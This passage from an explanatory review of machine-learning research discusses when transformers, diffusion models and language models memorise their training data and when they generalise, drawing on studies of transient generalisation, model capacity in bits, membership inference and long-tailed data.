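Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, gave a similar explanation using singular learning theory. They could estimate the theory's measure of complexity, λ, directly from the trained transformers, without needing a Python program.

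In the experiments, transformers trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. For 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. As the theory requires, λ for the memorising solution increased with the number of tasks, and it first exceeded λ for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transient generalisation first appeared. But λ for the memorising solution stopped increasing above 32 tasks, which suggests that these transformers only approximated the memorising predictor.

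The method can measure only solutions that some transformer has reached, so it cannot predict when a switch will happen. The theory also implies that transformers should always switch away from ridge regression eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether this was due to limited capacity, too little training or a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

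### Whether the general rule can last

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that transformers above the threshold only become more like ridge regression, which was based on the distance to ridge regression alone. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance to the memorising predictor, and found that transformers trained on many tasks approached both predictors, but approached the memorising one faster. They suspect that these transformers would also switch after enough training.

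*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) suggests that "the threshold" may refer to two different things. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of chains, which are tables of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The transformer could memorise or generalise, and in either case could use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, so four predictors were possible.

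With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers memorised without ever learning the general rule for pairs. This threshold depended on which circuit formed first. Near the threshold, some transformers learned the rule and others only memorised, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Slowing the learning of the general circuit without changing the architecture roughly doubled the threshold. The outcome therefore depends on the speed of learning as well as on complexity and loss.

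Gibson and colleagues estimate that a second threshold lies at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds the general rule is transient. Above the second, they expect it to last indefinitely, because the transformer can no longer store and retrieve the chains. They extrapolated this estimate from smaller numbers of chains, where the switch to memorisation came later as the number grew. If the estimate is right, these transformers keep the general rule because they lack the capacity to memorise the chains, and pressure to predict well would otherwise remove it.

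Their analysis of the circuits also complicates the contrast between a table and a rule. The memorising circuit condenses the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, and a later layer uses the summary to retrieve that chain's probabilities. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from another chain, the transformer made predictions for the other chain. The transformer therefore uses one mechanism for all the memorised chains. With enough chains and a large enough summary, a circuit of the same kind can also learn the general rule.

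Cagnetta and Christensen explain the order of learning in the urn task without assuming a bias towards simplicity. A learner's excess loss is roughly the number of quantities it must estimate divided by twice the number of draws it has seen. With 32 colours, learning the general rule means estimating about 32 × 32 = 1,024 quantities, however many urns there are. Memorising 512 urns means estimating about 32 × 512 = 16,384. After 100,000 draws, a learner would be within about 0.005 nats of the best general rule but still about 0.08 nats from the best memorising predictor. The general rule therefore becomes useful first, and memorising predicts better once there are enough data to estimate the urns accurately.

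These predictions closely matched the behaviour of one-layer transformers without any fitted constants. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a learner will inevitably lose the general rule as the data grow, unless something limits its parameters or training. Limited capacity is one such constraint, so their conclusion is compatible with a second threshold like the one Gibson and colleagues propose.

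Whether two separate circuits have to compete is less clear. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that in kernel methods, which use fixed features, the generalising solution is a simplified version of the memorising one that keeps only the broad statistics of the training tasks, such as their average and spread. The learner picks up these statistics first, then memorises by adding finer detail. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that the outcome depends on the variety of tasks. The model's training loss falls steadily with either 10 or 100 tasks, but its test loss rises with 10 and falls with 100.

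When Singh and colleagues wrote, nobody had documented such a loss in large language models, and they suggest that the many rare words in natural language may explain why. In their experiments, making some characters much rarer than others delayed both the emergence and the decline of copying. But when the imbalance was extreme, copying never emerged.

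## Image generators whose ideal training solution is to copy

A transformer that memorises its urns can still make good predictions for new draws from them. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, are a more extreme case because a model that reached the lowest possible loss on its training images could only reproduce them.

### Removing noise

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and having the model estimate the originals. The loss is the squared difference between estimate and original, averaged over the training images and over noise levels from slight to overwhelming. To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise and moves it part of the way towards the model's estimate. It repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until a clean image is left.

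We can work out exactly which estimates minimise the loss. A noisy input y could have come from any of the training images, but the network has to give a single estimate, f. If the original was image x₁ with probability w₁, image x₂ with probability w₂ and so on, the expected loss for this input is

w₁(f − x₁)² + w₂(f − x₂)² + …

This is smallest where its slope with respect to f is zero, which gives

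f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The best estimate is therefore an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each one is to be the original. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each weight is proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the noisy input and that training image.

Suppose each "image" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. With σ = 0.5 and a noisy value of 0.3, the distances are 1.3 and 0.7, so the weights are in the ratio e^(−3.38) to e^(−0.98), or 0.034 to 0.375. Scaled to add up to 1, they are about 0.08 and 0.92, and the estimate is 0.83. The table shows the results for the same noisy value at other noise levels.

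| Standard deviation of the noise | Weight on −1 | Weight on +1 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.354 | 0.646 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.834 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

As the noise shrinks, the average becomes a single training point. A simple generator might move the sample halfway to the estimate each time the noise halves. Starting from 0.3 at σ = 0.5, the sample would go to 0.57, 0.78, 0.89 and eventually 1. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback, in which moving closer to a training image gives that image more weight, and the estimate then pulls the sample more strongly towards it.

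Suppose the training points −1 and +1 were drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate for new draws from that curve is y/(1 + σ²), which is 0.24 for the noisy value of 0.3. But on the two training points, this estimate has an expected loss of 0.66, more than twice the 0.31 for the memorised estimate of 0.83.

The loss here has a single best solution, unlike in Zhao's example with two weights. Bell-curve noise can turn any training image into any noisy input, however improbably, so the formula determines the best estimate for every input. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that this rules out benign overfitting. A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new images, but a diffusion model that has fully memorised its training set can generate only copies.

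### Two networks that draw the same new face

Trained networks often do not copy their training images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate sets of celebrity faces, after removing near-duplicates. The images measured 80 × 80 pixels, and each network had 7.6 million parameters. The researchers gave both networks in a pair the same starting noise and compared the faces they generated.

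When trained on 1 to 100 images each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training images. With 1,000, the faces resembled particular training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the images in either training set. Networks trained on separate sets of 20,000 small bedroom pictures also generated similar images to each other.

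This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a good average score on test images, because it shows that the result hardly depends on which images the network trained on. Some pairs of faces still diverged partway through generation. Agreement between the networks doesn't prove that they learned the true distribution of faces, since two networks with the same bias could make the same mistakes, but the high quality of the images suggests that any such mistakes were modest.

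As the training sets grew, the networks became worse at removing noise from their training images and better at removing it from new ones, until they performed equally well on both at 100,000 images. The networks that generalised best were therefore furthest from the lowest possible training loss.

### Too many images to store

A simple explanation is that the network was too small to store the larger sets. It has 7.6 million parameters, while 100 of these faces contain 640,000 pixels and 100,000 faces contain 640 million. Other results are consistent with this explanation. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a leading diffusion model memorised noticeably when its CIFAR10 training set was cut to 5,000 or 2,000 images. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found that wider networks could memorise more CIFAR10 images and church photographs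 before they began to generalise. Around the transition to generalisation, some models repeatedly generated images that were not in the training set, much as an overloaded memory can blend the patterns stored in it.

Limited capacity can change whether memorising or generalising gives the lower training loss. In a made-up example with 1,000 training images, a generalising network has a loss of 10 on every image, while a memorising network has a loss of 0 on the images it stores and 100 on the rest. Memorising then gives a lower average loss only if the network can store more than 900 images.

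In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) made this comparison precise for artificial data drawn from clusters. They calculated the training loss of a model that stores as many examples as it can, and of a model that uses the true clusters. The model size at which storing examples gave the lower loss closely predicted the size at which trained models switched from generalising to memorising. In this setting, small models generalise because they can't store enough examples to get a lower loss by memorising.

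But limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks generalise even when they have ample capacity to memorise their training data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained each network for a fixed 1,000 passes through its data, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the networks lacked the capacity to store 100,000 images or only needed more training to memorise them.

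### Stopping before the copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed networks throughout training on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. The network in the main experiment had 4 million parameters. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

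The networks reached their best image quality after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 4.9 million for 16,384. In between, a network generates good new images even if it has enough capacity to memorise its data. Larger datasets lengthen this period. Widening the network shortened both times by about the same factor.

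Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same pattern in much larger networks. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR10 images. By the end of training, 1 per cent of generated images were copies with the largest training set, and 100 per cent were copies with the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set just as memorisation began, the network generated varied, realistic images and no copies. Memorisation time also grew in proportion to dataset size in a diffusion model that generates text.

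They also repeated the experiment with two separate sets of only 2,048 face images each. The two networks generated nearly identical images early in training, then diverged as each began to copy its own set. Networks can therefore generate nearly identical images even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training sets, although the early images were not always coherent.

The delay arises because neural networks generally learn smooth functions before abrupt ones, and the memorising solution is abrupt at low noise. In the one-dimensional example, the memorising estimate has a slope of 1/σ² halfway between the training points, which is 4 when σ is 0.5 and 25 when σ is 0.2. The slope of the generalising estimate is always below 1.

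Favero and colleagues explain why the delay grows with the dataset. To memorise, a network has to learn a separate local correction around each training image. With P images, each correction affects only about 1/P of the loss, so gradient descent takes about P times as long to learn it. Structure shared by all the images affects the whole loss, so learning it takes no longer as P grows. They derived this for kernel methods, and Bonnaire and colleagues obtained a similar result for networks in which only the last layer learns. By the same argument, an image that appears 100 times in the training set should take about a hundredth of the time to memorise.

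The relevant unit of time is less clear, and nobody has reconciled the conflicting results. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, so that each image appeared equally often whatever the size of the dataset. Memorisation time still grew in proportion to the number of images, which suggests that copying doesn't depend only on how often the network sees each image. Favero and colleagues found that the number of steps mattered and the number of images per step hardly did, whereas Marion and Wu found that doubling the number of images per step roughly halved the number of steps before memorisation.

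Capacity still matters in this explanation. Bonnaire and colleagues expect each network to have its own limit on the size of dataset it can memorise, however long it trains. Below that limit, the network generalises only if training stops early enough.

### Copying patches instead of pictures

Kamb and Ganguli propose that the network's architecture prevents it from computing the ideal estimate. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. This leads to two restrictions:

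- Locality means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it.
- Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, so the network treats a patch the same wherever it appears.

They derived the estimate with the lowest training loss under these restrictions. It has the same form as before, but it averages the central pixels of training patches instead of whole training images. Each part of the picture moves towards a matching patch, and distant parts can move towards patches from different images. The result is a mosaic that may not look like any training image.

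Their simplest example has a training set of one black image and one white image. Without the restrictions, the ideal model can generate only these two. With neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels, it can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. This allows stripes two pixels wide, where six of the nine pixels in each neighbourhood share the centre pixel's colour, but not stripes one pixel wide, where only three do.

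Kamb and Ganguli then compared this formula with trained networks on four collections of small images. They measured the size of the neighbourhoods at each stage of generation from the networks, but otherwise used only the training images. Given the same starting noise, the formula typically accounted for between 89 and 96 per cent of the variation in a network's output. It also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of generation, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels across, so one part of the picture can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

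The match was weaker for a network with attention layers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. The formula typically accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the network's output, compared with 48 per cent for the ideal copier. The network often produced a coherent object where the formula produced a jumble of patches. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also reports that combining local denoisers produces results similar to those of trained networks.

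These results show that new images alone are not evidence of a compact internal model. Kamb and Ganguli's formula needs every patch in the training set, so it amounts to a very large lookup table. It generates new images because it looks up small patches separately. A trained network may compute a similar function more compactly, but the similarity of their outputs doesn't show that it does.

The source of the locality is also in dispute. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that it comes from statistical patterns in the images. One of Kamb and Ganguli's results is consistent with this. Their U-Net, a network that processes an image at several scales, could use the whole image for every pixel, but on most of the collections it behaved as if it used only each pixel's neighbourhood and distance from the image's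 edge.

But an experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues shows that architecture matters too. They shuffled the pixels of 100,000 face images, using the same shuffle for each. This removed no information, so an ideal denoiser could undo the shuffle and do just as well. The network did much worse on the shuffled faces than on ordinary ones. Its architecture evidently suits data in which neighbouring pixels are related.

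Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the network's bias differently, as a preference for wave-like patterns that follow the outlines and smooth areas of an image. The preference appeared even where it made denoising worse. In pictures of a single disc, which vary in only five ways, the network kept extra wave patterns that an ideal denoiser would remove. According to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), transformers do not appear to have this preference. Since transformers can also generate new images, the preference cannot explain why diffusion models in general generalise.

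### New images and good images

Marion and Wu argue that researchers have largely explained why large diffusion models don't memorise. If copying starts after 300 training steps per image, a model trained on 100 million images would start copying after 30 billion steps. The rate depends on the network and optimiser, but memorising a dataset of that size would still take far longer than any practical training run. This estimate applies to the dataset as a whole, and commercial image generators have still reproduced some of their training images.

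Their main criticism is that avoiding copies explains only half of generalisation. They distinguish novelty, which means not copying the training data, from fidelity, which means matching the true distribution of images. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity. They tested the existing explanations by training networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 CIFAR10 images, and found gaps in each:

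- Capacity does not explain why larger networks began memorising sooner but also reached better fidelity before that point. If the ratio of capacity to data determined generalisation, making the network larger should have had the opposite effect to adding data, but both improved fidelity.
- Early stopping explains why the images are new but not why they are good. Fidelity also depended on how training proceeded, with smaller batches and larger learning rates giving better results. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues had shown that large learning rates can keep a network from settling at the copying solution, but that theory describes the end of training, whereas the improvement appeared long before.
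- Architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but the optimiser still has to select one of them. Marion and Wu used only one type of architecture, so their experiments do not show how the two interact.

They also found that in some runs fidelity improved, worsened and improved again while the training loss kept falling. This resembles double descent, but the generated images moved away from both the training and the test images, so ordinary overfitting cannot explain it. The cause is unknown, and the pattern did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

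Favero and colleagues measured how often new outputs are also correct, using strings from an artificial grammar whose rules build short pieces into longer ones. In one setting, a model needed about 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. A model trained on 16,384 strings generated new and mostly valid strings before it started copying, while one trained on 256 generated valid strings only by copying. In a setting with more levels of rules, a model trained on too few strings learned the rules for short pieces but never those for the longest ones. Stopping early would have prevented this model from copying, but its strings would still have broken the rules for the longest pieces.

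### Why less loss can mean less generalisation

Further training brings a diffusion model with enough capacity closer to a compact internal model only up to a point, which suggests that pressure to predict well is not enough to produce one. At first, learning the structure that images share is the quickest way to reduce the loss. Once the network has learned most of that structure, it can reduce the loss further only by fitting individual training images. If training reached the minimum loss, the network would no longer generalise at all. This memorising solution is also far from compact, since it consists of a short formula and the entire training set.

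Such a model can therefore generate new images only because something keeps it from reaching the minimum. This applies only to repeated training on a fixed set of images. If every training image were new, the denoiser that matches the true source would have the lowest average loss. In the one-dimensional example, with endless fresh draws from the bell curve, the best estimate for a noisy value of 0.3 would be 0.24 instead of 0.83.

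## How many bits a language model can store

The experiments on image generators suggest that limited capacity can prevent copying, but they did not measure capacity in bits. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) does this for language models, estimating that transformers similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

### Separating stored text from predictable text

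A model that completes a training text correctly may have stored it, or may just be good at predicting text of that kind. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model of the general distribution. Each model encodes the text in −log₂ p bits, as in Alice's messages to Bob, and

memorised bits = code length with the reference model − code length with the trained model

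or zero if the difference is negative. If a text takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. The underlying definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, and the code lengths are an estimate that researchers can compute.

One example in the paper is the question "What is 2^100?" followed by its 31-digit answer. A reference model that guessed each digit at random would need about 103 bits to encode the answer, while one that could do the arithmetic would need almost none. If the trained model assigns the answer a probability close to 1, it has memorised about 103 bits relative to the first reference model and almost none relative to the second. A correct answer therefore need not count as memorised, even if the calculation was in the training data, because the measure depends on what the reference model can compute.

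### Filling models with random strings

Random data avoid this difficulty. Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704. No model can encode an unseen string in fewer bits on average, and one string contains no information about another, so any saving on the training strings must come from storing them.

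The models had roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps. They memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits they memorised levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9 per cent.

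A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored about 25.1 million bits. At 704 bits per string, about 35,700 strings would fill it. If it trained on 100,000 strings, it could store at most 36 per cent of their content.

The plateau measures how much a model stores through training, so it is a lower bound on what the weights could hold. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same method to a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly.

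They also studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters, those attached to attention layers stored 2.03 bits per parameter, and those attached to the layers that process each position separately stored 3.06. Capacity therefore depends on more than the number of parameters.

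The training objective also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues taught an adapter three-digit addition using either supervised training, which lowered the loss on the given answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers that the model produced itself. At the same accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When the researchers planted two-digit secrets in some of the training data, supervised training stored 92 per cent of the secrets' bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely produced a secret by chance and so was almost never rewarded for one.

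### Why facts give a lower figure

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge language models can store and arrived at about 2 bits per parameter. They invented people with random attributes, such as birth dates, universities and employers, which came to 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. They then trained models on English biographies of these people. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times peaked at between 2.0 and 2.3 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times reached about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of about 3.8 million people, including their names.

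Part of the difference is that Morris and colleagues counted savings on every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also stored the facts in a more useful form. After further training on questions and answers, they could give a person's birth date, while a model that has stored a random string can only reproduce it. Training length also differed. With 2,048 strings per step, a model in the random-string experiment would be trained on each of 35,700 strings about 57,000 times.

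However, wording and training length cannot explain the whole gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bare facts instead of sentences. Each fact had the form (Paris, capital of, France), but with random content and one token per item. Training repeated each fact up to 40,000 times, but the transformers still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets.

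Different standards of success may explain some of the remaining difference. Basareh and colleagues required a transformer to get every fact right, while Morris and colleagues took the largest total stored from any dataset, including datasets too large to memorise fully. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, an adapter stored 98 per cent of 800 random strings (1.0 bits per parameter), 93 per cent of 1,600 (1.9 bits) and 54 per cent of 3,200 (2.2 bits). Requiring nearly complete recall would therefore have lowered the estimate.

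Basareh and colleagues also report that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width. This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter because the exponential result excludes the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for each token. To memorise 49,920 facts, a transformer needed a width of only 19 and 4,617 parameters outside the table, but the table had about 316,000. If we count every parameter, storage levels off at about 2 bits per parameter.

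### When the training text outgrows the model

Web text contains general patterns as well as details particular to individual texts. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on the full data distribution as a reference, and trained smaller models on subsets of different sizes. As the subsets grew, total memorisation rose until it reached a model's capacity, then fell while predictions on new text improved. Double descent in the test loss began when the dataset contained more bits of information than the model could store.

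This is another possible reason why, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes, studies of how language models scale generally do not show double descent. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and each token carries just one bit that the model could store. The text then contains 20 bits per parameter, more than five times the model's capacity, so models trained on this much text are all past the peak.

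The measured fall in memorisation depends partly on the reference model. Suppose a small model would need 210 bits to encode a text it had never seen, but needs only 190 after training on it, so it has stored 20 bits about the text. If the large reference model needs 185, the formula gives zero, because the reference still predicts the text better. The amount of stored detail may therefore fall less than measured.

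### Whether running out of space forces a model to generalise

Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this leads it to generalise. The arithmetic of compression makes this plausible. Storing 1,000 bits about one text can save at most about 1,000 bits, while storing a 1,000-bit pattern that saves one bit in each of 100,000 texts saves 100,000 bits.

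But networks can generalise before they run out of room to memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on half of all division questions modulo a prime. For the prime 113, memorising the answers to these questions as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. The transformers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter in a test that counted only the answers, so about 55,000 parameters should have been enough to memorise the training answers. Some larger transformers still learned the rule without a delay. The delay, known as grokking, appeared consistently only in even larger ones.

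Song and Ye explain this by comparing how quickly a network memorises and generalises. They measured the time needed to memorise random answers and found that it was approximately

12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. Answers that fill a tenth of the capacity take about 37 epochs to memorise, while answers that fill half of it take about 3,100. A network can therefore find the rule first even when it has room for all the answers. The size at which memorising became as fast as generalising correlated with the size at which grokking began, although the two did not match exactly.

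A shortage of space does not guarantee that a network will use the structure in its data. Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest transformer that could memorise each dataset, so these transformers had little spare capacity. In one kind of dataset every relation was symmetric, as with siblings, so half of the facts followed from the other half. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the transformers had to be as wide for these facts as for random ones. They could be narrower only when the researchers also tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. Both searches used the same loss and data, so whether the transformers benefited from the structure depended on the training settings.

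The difficulty of the general rule also matters. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) compares modular addition with a more complex task that should take the same capacity to memorise. With 3,000 training examples, the harder task showed clear double descent, but addition did not. A storage limit can help explain where the double descent peak occurs, but it does not determine whether the peak is visible.

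### Dataset size and training time

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) dispute the view, which they attribute to Morris and colleagues, that a model memorises first and starts to generalise only when its capacity is full. They trained transformers on six-token strings from an artificial grammar. Each string contained one token from each of six categories, and each category had ten tokens. Five of the categories always appeared in the same order, and the sixth came at the beginning or end.

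Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary takes 35.4 bits per string, while a model that has learned the grammar but not the training set needs 20.9. If a model encodes its training strings in fewer than 20.9 bits per string, it must have memorised something about them. Early in training, all three transformers improved on both training and unseen strings, approaching 20.9 bits on each set. The two larger ones began to memorise only later, and their predictions for unseen strings became worse.

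Memorising the training set could save the models only about one bit per string. The set contained one million of the two million grammatical strings, so a model that had memorised it would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits per string, compared with 20.9 for a model that had learned only the grammar. Without weight decay, the pressure to save that one bit was enough to damage the general solution.

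Capacity can explain why the three transformers reached different results. Half of the 100,000 possible five-token combinations were in the training set, and recording which half takes about 100,000 bits. The table compares this with rough estimates of each transformer's capacity, assuming 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Approximate parameters | Estimated capacity (bits) | Result after long training |
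|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7,000 | Stayed close to the grammar |
| 30,000 | 110,000 | Memorised moderately |
| 200,000 | 720,000 | Memorised strongly, with much worse predictions for unseen strings |

The two studies are compatible because Morris and colleagues compared models at the end of long training runs on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through training on a fixed dataset. A model can learn general patterns early and then memorise its dataset if it has enough capacity and time, as the transformers trained on urns did. The same model would lack the capacity to memorise a much larger dataset. The 2025 abstract by Morris and colleagues described the point where capacity fills as the start of "grokking", but the 2026 version drops the word, which did not fit a comparison between datasets.

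### A low average and a few well-remembered texts

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, its capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, so it can store at most a tiny fraction of its training data word for word.

This average is a poor guide to how much of any one text a model has memorised, because a model need not divide its capacity evenly. Suppose a book has 100,000 tokens and a good general model needs 3 bits to encode each one. Memorising the book would take 300,000 bits, so one per cent of the model's capacity would be enough for 960 such books. The 96,000 books that would fill the model completely would make up less than 0.07 per cent of the training tokens.

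Repetition is one cause of uneven memorisation. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) that models reproduce more of their training text when it appears more often in the data, when the model is larger and when the prompt is longer. Other text also takes up capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts, each seen 100 times, with seven times as much irrelevant text, the amount of useful knowledge the model could store fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

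A model can also memorise a text that appears only once in its training data. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their web text and found that the most memorised passages tended to contain rare words. One was a string of Japanese words among about 260,000 mostly English training texts, and the model could reproduce all of it from its first token. These memorisation scores call for some caution, since a reference model that knows little Japanese would make any knowledge of Japanese look like memorisation.

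### Identifying texts from the training data

The low average makes it hard to tell whether an ordinary text was in the training data, a task called membership inference. At 0.002 bits per token, training on a 1,000-token text would shorten its code by about 2 bits on average. The whole text might take 3,000 bits, and the difference between an easy text and a hard one could be hundreds of bits, so a simple test based on low loss would mostly detect easy texts.

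Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well this test works from the ratio of model capacity to dataset size, and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula implies that the test does no better than guessing on an average text when a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example above has trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

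A stronger test adjusts for how difficult each text is. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on different samples of web text. For each text, they could then compare the tested model's loss with the losses of models that had trained on that text and models that had not. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 0.5.

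When models trained once on 20 tokens per parameter, the test did better than guessing but never reached 0.7, scoring 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts from late in training were easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success in identifying training texts and getting the model to reproduce them, so the two methods seem to detect different traces of memorisation.

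## Learning rules and isolated facts together

A language model's capacity limits how much it can memorise, but some things can only be memorised. No rule predicts that the capital of Australia is Canberra or that the past tense of "go" is "went". Alice saved no bits by listing the clerk's ten errors, because each error affected a single sum that never came up again. "Went" is worth storing because it improves predictions every time the word appears. A learner often can't tell in advance which exceptions will recur.

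### Why a good learner memorises useless examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data made up of many distinct types. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different settings. A few types are common, but the many rare ones can together make up a large share of the data. Many of these rare types will appear exactly once in a training set.

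If a type appears only once among n training examples but makes up about 1/n of all cases, it will probably come up again, so its label is worth memorising. Other one-off examples are outliers whose type will almost never recur. A learner that has seen only one example of each type can't tell the two apart, so it has to memorise the outliers as well to get the recurring types right.

Suppose there are 10,000 training images in ten classes, and 2,000 of them are the only examples of their type. Nothing in the other images predicts their labels. Half of the 2,000 belong to types that each make up one in 10,000 of all images, and the other half belong to types that practically never recur. A learner that memorises all 2,000 labels can recognise the 1,000 useful types, which together make up 10 per cent of future images. A learner that memorises none of them has to guess and gets a tenth of those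 images right, so its error rate is 9 percentage points higher. The other 1,000 labels take up memory but don't affect accuracy.

Feldman proves that, in a simplified model of this situation,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the average share of future cases that belong to a type seen once in training. In the example τ is 0.5/10,000, and a learner that guesses gets 1,800 of the one-off examples wrong, which again gives 9 points. Feldman also calculates the cost for a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 types and 50,000 examples. About 17 per cent of the examples are one-offs, and failing to fit them adds about 7 points to a lowest possible error of about 15 per cent.

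Benign overfitting explains how memorising noise can be harmless, and Feldman explains why a learner may need to do it. Feldman's argument covers only labels that can't be predicted from the rest of the data. If a mislabelled image belongs to a common type, the learner can infer the right label from other images of that type, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Arpit and colleagues found that regularisation can limit the memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy, which seems to count against this. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78 per cent on test images, so they must still have been memorising many real labels.

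### Training with and without an example

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They gave each training image a memorisation score, which is the chance that a network trained on the image labels it correctly, minus the chance that one trained without it does. If these chances are 95 and 15 per cent, the score is 0.8.

The researchers trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, and 4,000 each on handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, using a random 70 per cent of the training images each time. For any image, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. They also used the same networks to measure how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image.

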